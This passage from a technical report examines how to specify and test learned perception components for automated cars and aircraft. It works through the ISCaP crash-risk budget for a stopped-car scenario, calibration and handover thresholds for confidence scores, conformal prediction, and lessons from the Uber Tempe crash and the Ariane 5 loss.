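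Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, because false alarms from the perception system would otherwise have caused needless hard braking. The delay used up almost all the time left before the crash, and the car would have waited that second even with a perfect detector. Uber relied on the human operator to intervene, but she was looking at her phone. The Board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor. It also found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so a detector team could have met all its requirements without testing this case.

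### The Ariane 5 loss

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. *Ariane 5: Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the report of an inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traces the loss to a guidance unit that had worked on Ariane 4. Software in the unit aligned it before launch. On Ariane 4, this software had to keep running briefly after lift-off in case a late interruption forced a restart of the countdown. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the engineers left it in.

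The software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format with a maximum value of 32,767. Engineers had protected some such conversions against overflow but not this one, since Ariane 4 could not reach a value that large so early in flight. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast, so the conversion failed. The unit reported an error and shut down, as its specification required after any software exception. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then interpreted the error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

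The specification's rules for how the unit should handle an exception assumed a random hardware failure, in which case a backup would take over. The organisations involved had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification. The supplier could therefore show that the unit complied without testing it on that trajectory.

A system test might have exposed the problem, but the engineers considered the guidance unit already qualified, so they simulated it in their closed-loop tests. The inquiry board also concluded that a ground test of the unit alone would have exposed the failure if the testers had fed it signals based on the predicted Ariane 5 trajectory.

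### What component tests do better

The first advantage of a component test is speed. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to score one detector on recorded data, and three days to measure how well a simulated vehicle drove with it. On one graphics card, all 16 detectors would take about an hour to score and 48 days to simulate. A team that changes its detector every day cannot wait three days for each result, and flight tests take even longer.

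Component tests also help engineers find causes. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed 19 people at five companies that work on automated driving. One said that it is hard to find the module responsible when the whole function misses its target, and that modules may each work alone but behave strangely together. Testing each module separately lets engineers at least rule some out. Replacing one part with perfect data, as in *Beyond the Benchmark*, narrows the search further, because any remaining failure must come from somewhere else.

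Component tests can also cover conditions that nobody can arrange in flight. A detector team can assemble or simulate a thousand images of a glider crossing an aircraft's path with the sun at many different angles. Recorded data also lets the team give two detectors the same test, which is not quite possible on real roads because, as Philion and colleagues note, the traffic differs on every drive.

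A component test still can't replace a closed-loop test. It is most useful for rejecting bad components early and for comparing versions of one component when the rest of the system stays the same. Wang and colleagues cite research from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, in which open-loop error was a good predictor of closed-loop failures within one family of networks but not across families. Even within a family, it may not always predict them well. Aich and colleagues studied 82 variants of one network design, and the older formulas still predicted their driving poorly. However, they also varied the sensors and switched off random parts of some networks, which is a bigger change than most updates make.

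### What the test has to include about the system

To write a useful test, the detector team needs information that only other teams have. For the glider detector, it would include the following.

| Information about the system | What the detector team does with it |
|---|---|
| Paths, speeds and conditions of the intended flights, including departures from the ideal path | Includes images from steep turns and off-centre approaches |
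| Which outputs the planner receives, and after what filtering | Scores the tracks that reach the planner, at the confidence threshold in use |
| How long the aircraft can tolerate a missing or wrong track | Scores whole encounters and records the longest gap in each |
| What each kind of error makes the aircraft do | Reports missed crossing traffic separately from traffic flying away |
| Versions and settings of the tracker, planner and monitor | Repeats the combined test when any of them changes |
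| What later parts do with a fault message | Sends them one and checks that they do not read it as traffic |

Several engineers interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues described how hard it is to get such information. One could work out roughly how accurate a function needed to be, but not how precisely people had to label the training images, because that depended on how other developers' software worked. This engineer said that things easily get lost in so many translations between teams. Another said that the teams that use an output know exactly what they need from it, so most of the negotiation happens between neighbouring teams. A third warned that when a learned model is slightly off, the whole system may degrade completely. The researchers conducted the interviews in 2021 and 2022 and recruited partly through their own contacts, so the interviews show what problems exist but not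 how common they are.

*Safe and Effective* (2025), a defence report by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), acknowledges that technical measures of a module, or even of a system, may not correlate directly with performance in operation. It recommends that programme offices start talking to testers and operators early and keep revising the measures with them. It also recommends that contracts require suppliers to share information about how they designed a system. This would help with the requests in the table, because a detector supplier has no other right to see a competitor's planner settings. But revising a measure changes what a supplier has to deliver, so the contract has to specify who pays when the planner team's next version needs a different detector.

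The detector team can also build a small closed-loop test. In *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), a simulated car steered along 155 fixed routes without information about traffic, while a simple controller braked for whatever the perception software reported. The researchers counted how often the car failed to brake when it had to and how often it braked hard for no reason. A glider detector team could do the same with a controller that can only turn behind traffic, and count missed and needless turns. The results would show the team how its detector's errors affect a moving aircraft, months before the real planner is ready. They would not show that the aircraft is safe, just as the researchers say that their own results describe braking and not driving safety.

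## Counting only the perception errors that lead to harm

Recall counts harmless and dangerous misses alike. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for counting only the errors that could cause a crash. The method, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), is a template for an argument that connects a limit on vehicle crashes to error rates in single frames. A frame is one camera image or laser scan, together with the detector's output for it.

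### From a dangerous scenario to a single frame

ISCaP starts with the vehicle's hazard analysis, which lists the situations in which a wrong action could cause a crash. For each situation, engineers work out which sequences of perception errors would produce the wrong action. Salay and colleagues call a scenario paired with such a set of errors a hazardous misperception pattern. For example, when a car is waiting to turn left across traffic, the scenario might be that an oncoming vehicle is too close. The errors are any sequence of frames in which perception misses that vehicle, or misjudges its speed or position, for long enough that the car starts to turn. The pattern excludes overlooking a vehicle behind the car, because that error wouldn't cause the unsafe turn.

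The limit for one pattern is a product of three upper limits:

P(crash from this pattern, per frame) ≤ E × M × C

- **Exposure (E):** the probability that a randomly chosen frame is the last one of the dangerous scenario.
- **Misperception rate (M):** the share of those scenarios that contain a dangerous sequence of errors.
- **Crash rate (C):** the share of scenarios with such a sequence that end in a crash.

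Adding up the patterns gives the limit for the whole perception component:

P(crash caused by perception, per frame) ≤ R + Σ (Eᵢ × Mᵢ × Cᵢ)

R covers crashes that fit none of the listed patterns. The patterns in the sum cannot overlap, and engineers have to show, for each scenario, that perception cannot cause a crash without one of them. If they can show this, the formula works as a risk budget, so a project can allow more risk in one scenario if it allows less in another.

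A new detector mainly changes M, so ISCaP breaks M down further. Engineers list conditions that affect what perception can detect but not how the vehicle drives, such as rain or a crowded street. They multiply the error rate in each condition by how common the condition is. Finally, they calculate the probability of a dangerous sequence from the error rate in single frames. The detector team can measure that single-frame rate as the share of test frames from the relevant scenario and condition that contain the dangerous error. The paper's formal definition of this rate has a misprint that would count the frames without the error, but its tables use the correct rate.

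### The stopped car

The worked example is an automated car driving through a small city in clear summer daylight at up to 40 kilometres per hour. A learned detector finds other vehicles in lidar scans, which measure distance with laser pulses, at ten frames per second. If a stopped car is ahead, the automated car should brake comfortably and stop 4 metres short of it. From 40 kilometres per hour, this takes about 35 metres and 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames.

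If perception loses the stopped car, the automated car stops braking and may accelerate. Salay and colleagues used simulation and simple physics to find that the worst moment for this is when the automated car is 19.65 metres from the stopped car and has slowed to about 7.9 metres per second. If it then accelerates for 0.48 seconds, it reaches 9.4 metres per second with 15.5 metres left, and emergency braking from that speed takes about 15.4 metres. If the interruption lasts any longer, the automated car will hit the stopped car.

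At ten frames per second, 0.48 seconds is five frames. But the detector feeds a tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame and drops one only after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames. The detector must therefore miss the stopped car in at least 9 + 5 = 14 frames to cause a crash. To be cautious, Salay and colleagues treat any approach with 14 or more misses as dangerous, even if the misses are not consecutive.

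They divide the scenes into crowded ones, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, and all others.

| | Uncrowded | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with a 99% confidence margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 in 100,000 | 206 in 100,000 |
| Share of scenes, with margin | 97.3% | 4.3% |
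| Contribution to M | 1.1 in 100,000 | 8.9 in 100,000 |

The fourth row comes from the same binomial formula used for the no-entry signs. Adding the two contributions gives an M of about 1 in 10,000 approaches.

To estimate exposure (E), Salay and colleagues assume an intersection every 500 metres, with a stopped car at each one. The automated car covers 1.11 metres per frame at full speed, so E is 1.11 / 500, or about 0.0022. They set C to 1, which assumes that every dangerous sequence ends in a crash. The result is 0.0022 × 0.0000998 × 1, or 2.2 in 10 million.

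The bound of 2.2 in 10 million is a probability per frame, and the car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so the bound is about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one every 126 hours. The lane-keeping car in Shahbeigi and colleagues' case study had a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is almost 800,000 times stricter. Comparing the per-frame figure directly with an hourly limit would make the detector look 36,000 times safer than the calculation shows.

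One crash in 126 hours is an upper bound on the crash rate, not an estimate of it. The same calculation gives less than one crash in 20,000 hours when it uses the measured miss rates without the added confidence margins.

### What the bound tells the detector team to do

Crowded scenes contribute 89 per cent of the bound, although they make up only about 3.5 per cent of all scenes and the measured miss rate in them is lower. This is because the team had only 67 crowded frames to test. Three misses in 67 frames is a rate of 4.5 per cent, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate of 11 per cent. Salay and colleagues expected crowding to make misses more common, but their data can't show whether it does.

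The easiest way to improve the bound is therefore to test more crowded frames. If the team tested as many crowded frames as other frames, and still measured 4.5 per cent, the bound would fall to about one crash in 1,100 hours without any change to the detector.

The formula can also convert a crash limit into a limit on the detector's miss rate. Suppose the project allows one crash in 10,000 hours from this scenario. The car meets about 80 stopped cars an hour, so M must not exceed 1.25 in a million, which requires a miss rate of at most 5.5 per cent in both conditions. The measured 5.2 per cent in uncrowded scenes is already low enough, but proving it requires narrowing the confidence margin to 0.3 percentage points, which takes about 36,000 independent frames. The requirement for the detector team should therefore state the miss-rate limit, which frames count, and how many to test.

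*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) also finds that the same probability of perception failure reduces safety more in some situations than in others. In its model, failures on open roads reduce safety more than failures at intersections when the car drives fast, and less when it drives slowly. The paper recommends improving perception first for fast driving on open roads and last for slow driving on them.

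### Where the bound can be wrong

The calculation assumes that misses in successive frames are independent. If they are, the bound is far too pessimistic. The tracker drops the car only after nine misses in a row. With an 11 per cent chance of a miss in each frame, the probability of such a run somewhere in 55 frames is about 1 in 10 million. The bound uses about 1 in 500 because it counts 14 misses in any order.

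But misses can cluster, as with the faded no-entry signs, and Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may miss an unusual car in every frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 is like that, M rises elevenfold and the true crash rate could reach one in about 11 hours, so one in 126 hours is no longer an upper bound. The researchers suggest using separate formulas for typical and unusual cars, which requires finding out which cars are unusual to the detector.

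The list of hazards may also be incomplete. The case study covers one scenario and one type of error, and gives no value for R. To estimate R, Salay and colleagues suggest using a US list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6 per cent. They note that this assumes automated cars crash in the same ways as human drivers. The Tempe crash is a counterexample, because the car's software discarded the pedestrian's past positions each time it reclassified her, for example as a bicycle, and human drivers don't make that error. The 0.6 per cent is also a share of past crashes, so it needs converting before anyone can add it to a probability per frame.

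With a new detector, the team only has to measure the frame-level rates again, and the rest of the ISCaP argument still holds. A new tracker, however, could change the figure of 14 misses. If the tracker dropped an object after four misses instead of nine, that figure would fall to nine. The bound would then exceed one crash per hour, even with the same detector and test results.

A new planner can also change which errors and situations are dangerous. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) generates dangerous scenes that target a particular planner's weaknesses, then retrains the planner on them. In a closed-loop test of dangerous scenarios, one planner's collision rate fell by 18.3 percentage points after training on its own scenes, but by only 6.7 points after training on scenes made for another planner. The same paper reports that 95.9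 per cent of this planner's collisions before retraining were planning failures despite reliable detection, so no perception requirement would have prevented them.

Engineers can partly automate the search for errors that matter to a given planner. The method in *Check Your Blind Spots* adds a hypothetical object to the scene at one location after another and records where it would change the planner's action. For a simple braking controller, these locations form a corridor ahead of the car. The corridor changes with speed and path, and disappears when the car is already braking as hard as it can. The paper uses a map of these locations to choose which parts of an image to examine in high resolution. In about 98 per cent of frames from recorded drives, this led to the same action as examining the whole image, while using about a quarter of the pixels. A detector team could use the same map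 to decide which misses to count, and redraw it whenever the planner changes. Because the method treats each frame separately, engineers can't use it to determine how many consecutive misses the system tolerates.

Another approach, the perception contract, avoids the independence assumption by limiting the error in every frame. For each true situation, the contract states which perception outputs the controller can receive and still keep the vehicle safe. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, applied this to simulated cars that follow another vehicle using a camera. They took 45 runs in which perception errors had made the car unsafe. In each, their software worked out which true situations could explain the detector's output and acted on the riskiest one. This kept the car safe in 33 runs, and the corrected runs took only 2.8 per cent longer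 on average. They attribute the other 12 failures to the contract, which they had learned from data and which did not cover all the detector's errors.

### Later uses of hazard-specific measures

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) reuse the stopped-car case with a camera-based detector. They let an algorithm group the test images by weather, type of road, time of day and image quality, instead of choosing conditions such as crowding by hand. The detector was unreliable in two of the ten resulting groups, one of which was poorly lit city streets on clear nights. They therefore excluded both groups from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car may operate. This is a useful addition to ISCaP because the test results directly shape that domain.

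Their bound is much worse, at 5.1 in 10,000 per frame, or about one crash every three minutes. They skip the step from single frames to 14 misses and multiply a miss rate of 23 per cent directly by the exposure. This isn't cautious, even though it counts a single missed frame as a crash, because it gives each approach only one frame in which to fail. At that rate, the detector would miss 14 or more of 55 frames on about 40 per cent of approaches even if the misses were independent, so including the step would have made the bound worse.

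Hazard-specific measures can also change which design looks better. Liao and colleagues tested whether adding roadside lidar to a car's own lidar improves detection at an intersection. The roadside sensors raised an ordinary detection score from 57.0 to 67.5, but they raised a safety-oriented score, which penalises boxes placed too far away, only from 55.1 to 55.8. The combined system found more objects but tended to place them slightly too far away. A project that bought the roadside sensors for the ten-point gain might get little extra safety from them.

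### Training perception on the consequences of its errors

If engineers know which errors are dangerous, they can also train the detector to avoid them. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) did this for software that finds other aircraft in camera images. They combined it with a fixed controller that climbs or descends to avoid a collision, and calculated how much a missed detection would raise the risk in each situation. A miss raises the risk most when there is just enough time left to avoid the other aircraft, and not at all once a collision is inevitable.

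They used these risks to penalise dangerous misses more heavily during training and to generate more training images of situations in which a miss matters most. They then simulated 1,000 encounters in which the aircraft would come within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally of each other unless one took avoiding action. As with the crowded streets, most of the improvement came from choosing the right data. The additional images alone reduced these near-collisions by 33 per cent compared with ordinary training, while the penalty alone helped only slightly. Using both reduced them by 37 per cent.

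Corso and colleagues stress that their method does not guarantee safety. The method also assumes that perception does not combine information over time, which rules out a tracker like the one in the stopped-car case. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) is closer to flow-down, since it searches for combinations of field of view and detection probability that keep an aircraft's collision risk acceptable. It models the detector with a conservative formula in which the probability of detection falls steadily with distance. The formula overstated the number of near-collisions but preserved the trends in safety, so designers could use such a model to compare specifications before they have a detector.

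In driving, Liao and colleagues added a similar penalty to SparseDrive, a model that learns perception and planning together. The share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent, averaged over ten training runs, while the standard detection score fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5. However, the test was open-loop because it used recorded drives.

Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a detector in a closed loop, where its output fed a controller that drove a simulated car. Training penalised wrong detections that led the car to break one of their four rules: avoid collisions, keep enough distance, do not brake needlessly and keep making progress. They compared this with training on detection accuracy alone and with a mixture of the two. The table shows their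 collision score, which adds up the square of the car's speed whenever it is in contact with something, so lower is better.

| Training | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 42.8 | 303.6 |
| Safety rules only | 25.1 | 47.4 |
| Both | 45.7 | 86.1 |

The safety rules made a large difference in fog, which the detectors had not been trained on. In clear weather, the mixture did slightly worse than accuracy alone. The paper does not report how much the scores varied or how many test drives they cover, so the small differences may be due to chance.

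The rule against needless braking is useful. Corso and colleagues left false detections out of their risk calculation because they did not raise collision risk. But false detections lead to needless takeovers, so a project that requires pilot trust needs a hazard-specific limit on them. That limit should count only false detections that last long enough to make the planner turn.

Training on rules can also reduce accuracy for objects the rules don't cover. Fan and colleagues' rules cover only objects ahead of the car in its own lane. In clear weather, training on the safety rules alone gave 84 per cent accuracy for those objects, compared with 54 per cent for training on accuracy alone. For all other objects, it gave 58 per cent, compared with 66 per cent. Those other objects include a car about to cut in from the next lane and a pedestrian about to step off the kerb. Elaine Herzberg would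 have been one of them until she reached the car's lane. An aircraft's rules would similarly have to cover a glider that is still well to the left of its path.

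## Specifying confidence scores

A detector that sometimes misjudges gliders can still be useful if each output comes with a confidence score, the stated probability that the output is right. When the score is low, the planner can keep further from the object. A similar score for the whole manoeuvre can be used to determine when the aircraft should hand control to the pilot. The requirement for a score should be based on the decision it supports, because a score can do very well on the usual measures and still lead to poor decisions.

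### Calibration and separation

For a calibrated score, the stated probability matches the success rate at every value:

P(right | score = s) = s

Testers rarely have enough outputs at each exact value, so they group nearby scores into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and success rate, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − sₖ|

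Here nₖ is the number of outputs in bin k, N is the total number of outputs, aₖ is the share of outputs in bin k that are correct, and sₖ is the bin's average score. Suppose 800 of 1,000 outputs each have a score of 95 per cent, and 96 per cent of them are correct. The other 200 each have a score of 60 per cent, and half of them are correct. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

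ECE depends on how the outputs are binned. If a bin contains a single output with a score of 0.9, the gap is 0.1 when the output is right and 0.9 when it is wrong, so the expected gap is 0.18 even for a perfectly calibrated score. In a very wide bin, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. A requirement that limits ECE therefore has to specify the bins and the minimum number of outputs in each.

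A useless score can also have a low ECE. Suppose an aircraft completes 95 per cent of its manoeuvres safely and gives every manoeuvre a score of 95 per cent. Its ECE is zero, but the pilot can't tell from the score whether the manoeuvre in progress is riskier than any other. The score lacks separation, usually called discrimination in the technical literature, because it does not distinguish successes from failures. A common measure of separation is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The constant score gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

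Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor separation. If every success scores 60 per cent and every failure 40 per cent, the scores separate the two perfectly, and engineers can use test results to relabel the 60s as near-certain successes. Relabelling cannot fix a score that is the same for successes and failures.

### The threshold for handing over

Suppose a failed manoeuvre costs 50 times as much as a handover. If the chance of success is p, continuing costs 50 × (1 − p) on average, and handing over costs 1. The two are equal when p is 0.98, so control should pass to the pilot whenever confidence is below 98 per cent. In general, with F as the cost of a failure and H as the cost of a handover:

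threshold = 1 − H / F

This assumes that the pilot always succeeds after taking over. If the pilot fails after 1 per cent of handovers, the expected loss from each handover is 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.5, and the threshold drops to 97 per cent. Haze may make the pilot less reliable too, so the right threshold can vary with conditions.

Suppose the aircraft that succeeds 95 per cent of the time also has a second score, which distinguishes manoeuvres that are likely to succeed from those that are less likely to. Out of 10,000 manoeuvres, it gives 9,000 a score of 99.5 per cent and the other 1,000 a score of 54.5 per cent, and each group succeeds at the rate predicted. The table assumes a threshold of 98 per cent and a pilot who always succeeds.

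| Policy | Failures | Handovers | Total cost, in handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 500 | 0 | 25,000 |
| Use the constant score of 95% | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Use the score that separates | 45 | 1,000 | 3,250 |

Both scores have an ECE of zero. The constant score is always below the threshold, so the aircraft never completes a manoeuvre by itself.

The threshold below which the pilot takes over also determines which calibration errors matter. If manoeuvres that score 98 per cent succeed 96 per cent of the time, they fail twice as often as their score implies, and the system still carries them out. If those that score 60 per cent succeed 58 per cent of the time, nothing changes, because the pilot takes over either way. Expected calibration error (ECE) can give more weight to the errors that matter less. A ten-point error at 60 per cent, in a fifth of all outputs, adds two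 points to the ECE without changing a decision, while a two-point error at 98 per cent, in a tenth of all outputs, adds only 0.2 points.

A better requirement would be that at least 98 per cent of manoeuvres with scores between 98 and 99 per cent succeed. Measuring a success rate of 98 per cent to within half a percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 3,000 independent manoeuvres. The requirement also needs a limit on how many safe manoeuvres the aircraft hands over. Otherwise, the supplier could pass by making every score too low.

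### Calibration in each operating condition

Suppose a detector gives 10,000 outputs a score of 95 per cent. Of these, 9,500 are routine, and 97.4 per cent of them are right. The other 500 concern aircraft close by, and only half of them are right. In total, about 9,250 + 250 = 9,500 outputs are right, which matches the stated 95 per cent. The score is therefore calibrated overall, but half of the errors come from the 5 per cent of outputs where there is least time to correct them.

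If a failure were ten times as bad as a handover, the threshold would be 90 per cent and the aircraft would keep control in all 10,000 cases. This would be the wrong decision in the close-in cases, where continuing is on average five times as bad as handing over.

The specification should require confidence scores to be calibrated separately for each operating condition, such as close range, haze or low sun. Testing ten conditions at 3,000 manoeuvres each would take 30,000 manoeuvres, so a project may have to accept wider margins for conditions in which a wrong score does little harm and concentrate its tests on the others.

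The supplier could also make the score depend on range, so that it is about 97 per cent for routine outputs and 50 per cent for close ones. This improves both separation and calibration. It works only if the component can detect close range in flight, and a detector that gets the glider's size wrong may also get its range wrong.

### Conformal prediction

Some components can replace a single answer and its score with a set of possible answers. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing the size of the set so that it contains the true answer at a stated rate. For a component that predicts where a glider will be in five seconds, it works like this:

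1. Engineers collect 99 encounters that they did not use for training.
2. They run the predictor on each one and measure the distance between the predicted and true positions.
3. They sort the 99 errors and, for a rate of 95 per cent, take the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 180 metres.
4. In flight, the component draws a circle with a radius of 180 metres around each predicted position, and the planner keeps clear of it.

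This method guarantees a probability of at least 95 per cent that a new glider will be inside its circle. The new encounter and the 99 old ones make 100. If nothing distinguishes the new one from the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest. With n encounters and a permitted miss rate of α, engineers take the error whose rank is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. A 99.9 per cent circle requires at least 999 encounters.

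The argument does not depend on how the predictor works, which makes the method attractive for learned components. But the guarantee also holds for a poor predictor, whose circle may be so large that the planner cannot find a way past it. A specification therefore has to limit the size of the circle as well as the miss rate.

The guarantee is also an average over the sets of encounters that engineers might have collected. The actual rate for any one circle typically differs from 95 per cent by about two percentage points with only 99 encounters, and by 0.7 points with 999.

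The ranking argument requires the new encounter to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that any order of the 100 would have been equally likely. This requirement fails when conditions change. Suppose engineers collected all their encounters in clear air, and haze doubles every error. The 180-metre circle then covers only the gliders whose error would have been under 90 metres in clear air. If the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread in both directions, the circle covers 53 per cent of gliders instead of 95. A new planner can have a similar effect, because other pilots may react differently to the way it flies.

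Successive frames of one encounter also depend on each other, so they do not count as separate examples. In addition, 95 per cent coverage at each moment does not mean 95 per cent coverage of the whole encounter. If an encounter involves 20 predictions and their misses are independent, the glider stays inside every circle only 36 per cent of the time. Engineers can avoid both problems by recording only the largest error in each encounter and applying the method to those errors. The circles become larger, but the guarantee then covers the whole encounter.

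Even when the assumptions hold, the rate is an average over all conditions, so a 95 per cent guarantee can be met even if the rate at close range is only 50 per cent. Calibrated scores have the same problem, and the remedy is similar. Engineers need a separate set of encounters, and a separate radius, for each condition.

### How later components use the score

How good a score has to be depends on the component that receives it. In *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024) start from a limit α on system failures and derive a requirement for one component's uncertainty estimate:

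Σ P(failure | l, z) × P(l | z) × P(z) < α

Here z is the type of situation, such as another vehicle being close, and l describes how well the uncertainty estimate matches the actual error. The sum covers every combination of z and l. Engineers estimate the first factor by running the later components on data, and they estimate the last factor from how common each situation is. The inequality then limits the middle factor, which is the one the supplier of the uncertainty estimate controls.

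Suppose that the failure limit is 5 per cent and that a detector's calibration error is low on 70 per cent of objects, medium on 20 per cent and high on 10 per cent. A simple tracker fails on none of the low-error objects, 10 per cent of the medium-error ones and 60 per cent of the high-error ones, for a total of 2 + 6 = 8 per cent, which exceeds the limit. A better tracker fails on none, 5 per cent and 20 per cent of these groups, for a total of 1 + 2 = 3 per cent, so the same detector meets the requirement when paired with it.

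Deglurkar and colleagues applied the method to a system that warns a landing pilot about vehicles on the runway, using data from 12 landing scenarios. A detector gives each possible vehicle a score in each image, and a tracker combines the scores into a probability that the vehicle exists. As calibration error rose, the trackers produced poor estimates more often. The increase was sharpest for the simplest tracker, which treated each score as accurate, and less sharp for two others that used the average and spread of recent scores.

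The trend arises partly because the researchers calculate calibration error separately for each tracked object. Suppose a detector gives many objects a score of 0.3 and 30 per cent of them are real. These scores are perfectly calibrated, yet the measured error is 0.7 for every real object and 0.3 for every false one. The measured error therefore depends partly on how hard the object was to judge, and a tracker is likely to do worse on hard objects.

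They also compared the three trackers with one that ignores the scores and only counts how often the detector reports the object. In a second test, they made the images brighter or darker and recorded the share of the brightness range in which each tracker stayed within set limits.

| Tracker | Missed objects | False objects | Brightness range within miss limit | Brightness range within false-object limit |
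|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the scores | 21.7% | 4.8% | 93% | 80% |
| Takes each score at face value | 28.6% | 3.2% | 22% | 0% |
| Feeds recent scores into a linear model | 22.7% | 7.5% | 77% | 56% |
| Looks up recent scores in past data | 20.4% | 7.9% | 82% | 17% |

Only one of the three trackers that used the scores missed fewer objects than the tracker that ignored them, and it reported more false objects. None of the three tolerated changes in brightness as well as the tracker that ignored the scores on these two measures. The researchers suggest that no tracker can do much when the detector itself fails in bad light. The 0 per cent in the table is odd, because the tracker with that result reported the fewest false objects at normal brightness. It may reflect the statistical margin, since the researchers counted a brightness level only if they were 90 per cent sure that the tracker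 met the limit.

The driving example shows how a planner can misuse a score. One planner was meant to rely less on predictions of other vehicles' paths, and more on keeping to its lane, as uncertainty rose from 0 to 1, but it drove best when the uncertainty was about 0.5. This is because its formula multiplies the penalty for collisions by the uncertainty u and divides the penalty for leaving the lane by 1 − u. The weight of collision avoidance relative to lane-keeping is therefore proportional to u × (1 − u), which peaks at 0.5. It is zero when the predictor is completely certain, so a more accurate uncertainty estimate could make this car more dangerous.

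A second planner kept further from other vehicles as uncertainty rose. It drove better overall than a planner that ignored uncertainty when it used one measure of uncertainty, but with another it drove worse overall while keeping further from traffic. The specification therefore has to state which measure of uncertainty to use, as well as its accuracy. All these results are open-loop, which Deglurkar and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

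### Combining scores from several components

The chance that a whole manoeuvre succeeds depends on several components, each with its own score. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose a way to combine these scores for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. Before the mission, engineers prove that the vehicle is safe if certain assumptions hold, for example that it responds to commands as modelled and that its sonar misses no obstacles. During the mission, a monitor estimates the probability that each assumption still holds. The proof and these probabilities together give a lower bound on the chance of success, because the mission can succeed even if an assumption fails.

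Requiring every assumption to hold at all times would make the bound too pessimistic, so the engineers identify when each one matters. If the vehicle has detected no obstacle, a missed obstacle matters and a false detection does not. If it has detected one, the reverse applies. The formula in the paper swaps these two conditions by mistake. A monitor built from that formula would ignore missed obstacles when they could cause a collision.

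Ruchkin and colleagues warn against multiplying the assumptions' probabilities, because one cause, such as murky water, can break several assumptions at once. Suppose four assumptions must all hold and each has a probability of 99 per cent. The combined probability is 99 per cent if they always fail together and 96 per cent if no two ever fail together. With a threshold of 98 per cent, the pilot takes over in the second case but not in the first. Multiplication gives 96.1 per cent, which is close to the worst case, so it does little harm here.

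Assuming that failures are independent is much more dangerous for backups, such as the two cameras that fog can blind at once. Two detectors that each find 90 per cent of gliders will together find 99 per cent if their misses are independent, but only 90 per cent if they always miss the same ones.

When all the components must work, a safe rule is to add up their permitted failure probabilities, whatever the causes of failure. To keep the combined confidence at 98 per cent or more, four components can each have a failure probability of 0.5 per cent. The rule may cause needless handovers if the components tend to fail together. Ruchkin and colleagues include no experimental results in their proposal and leave modelling such dependencies to later work.

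### Showing confidence to pilots

Pilots can make better decisions when they see an aid's current confidence. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter gave two groups of 15 instructor pilots a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working. The comparison does not show how well calibrated the displayed confidence had to be to produce these effects.

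Whether an aid reports status or gives commands also matters. Sarter and colleagues had 27 pilots, in three groups of nine, fly 20 approaches in icing conditions. One group had a status display, which showed what was happening, another had a command display, which showed how to respond, and the third had no aid. Accurate information from either display helped. When the information was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than those with no aid, especially if they had the command display. A "take over" message is a command, so errors near the handover threshold may do more harm than the same errors in a displayed percentage.

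The US defence research agency DARPA has studied similar displays for dogfights. According to DARPA's *ACE*, the agency's Air Combat Evolution programme aims to measure, calibrate, increase and predict trust in combat autonomy. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* reports that SoarTech tested a display of the AI's trustworthiness in the first phase.

*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes SoarTech's design, which draws on McGuirl and Sarter's experiment. In a virtual-reality cockpit, the autonomy flew the aircraft while the pilot did other tasks. The headset showed whether the fight was going well, warned of hard turns and displayed the estimated chance of winning, such as 75 per cent in the next 30 seconds. Pilots found it useful to see whether the fight was going well, though some wanted this only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning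 proved hard to compute, and Taylor concludes that the estimate has to be reliable to be useful. He gives no figures for its accuracy or its effect on trust.

The live-flight studies by Highland and colleagues and by Smith and Schnell do not fill this gap, because neither shows how a confidence score affects a pilot in flight. The programme partly funded Smith and Schnell's study.

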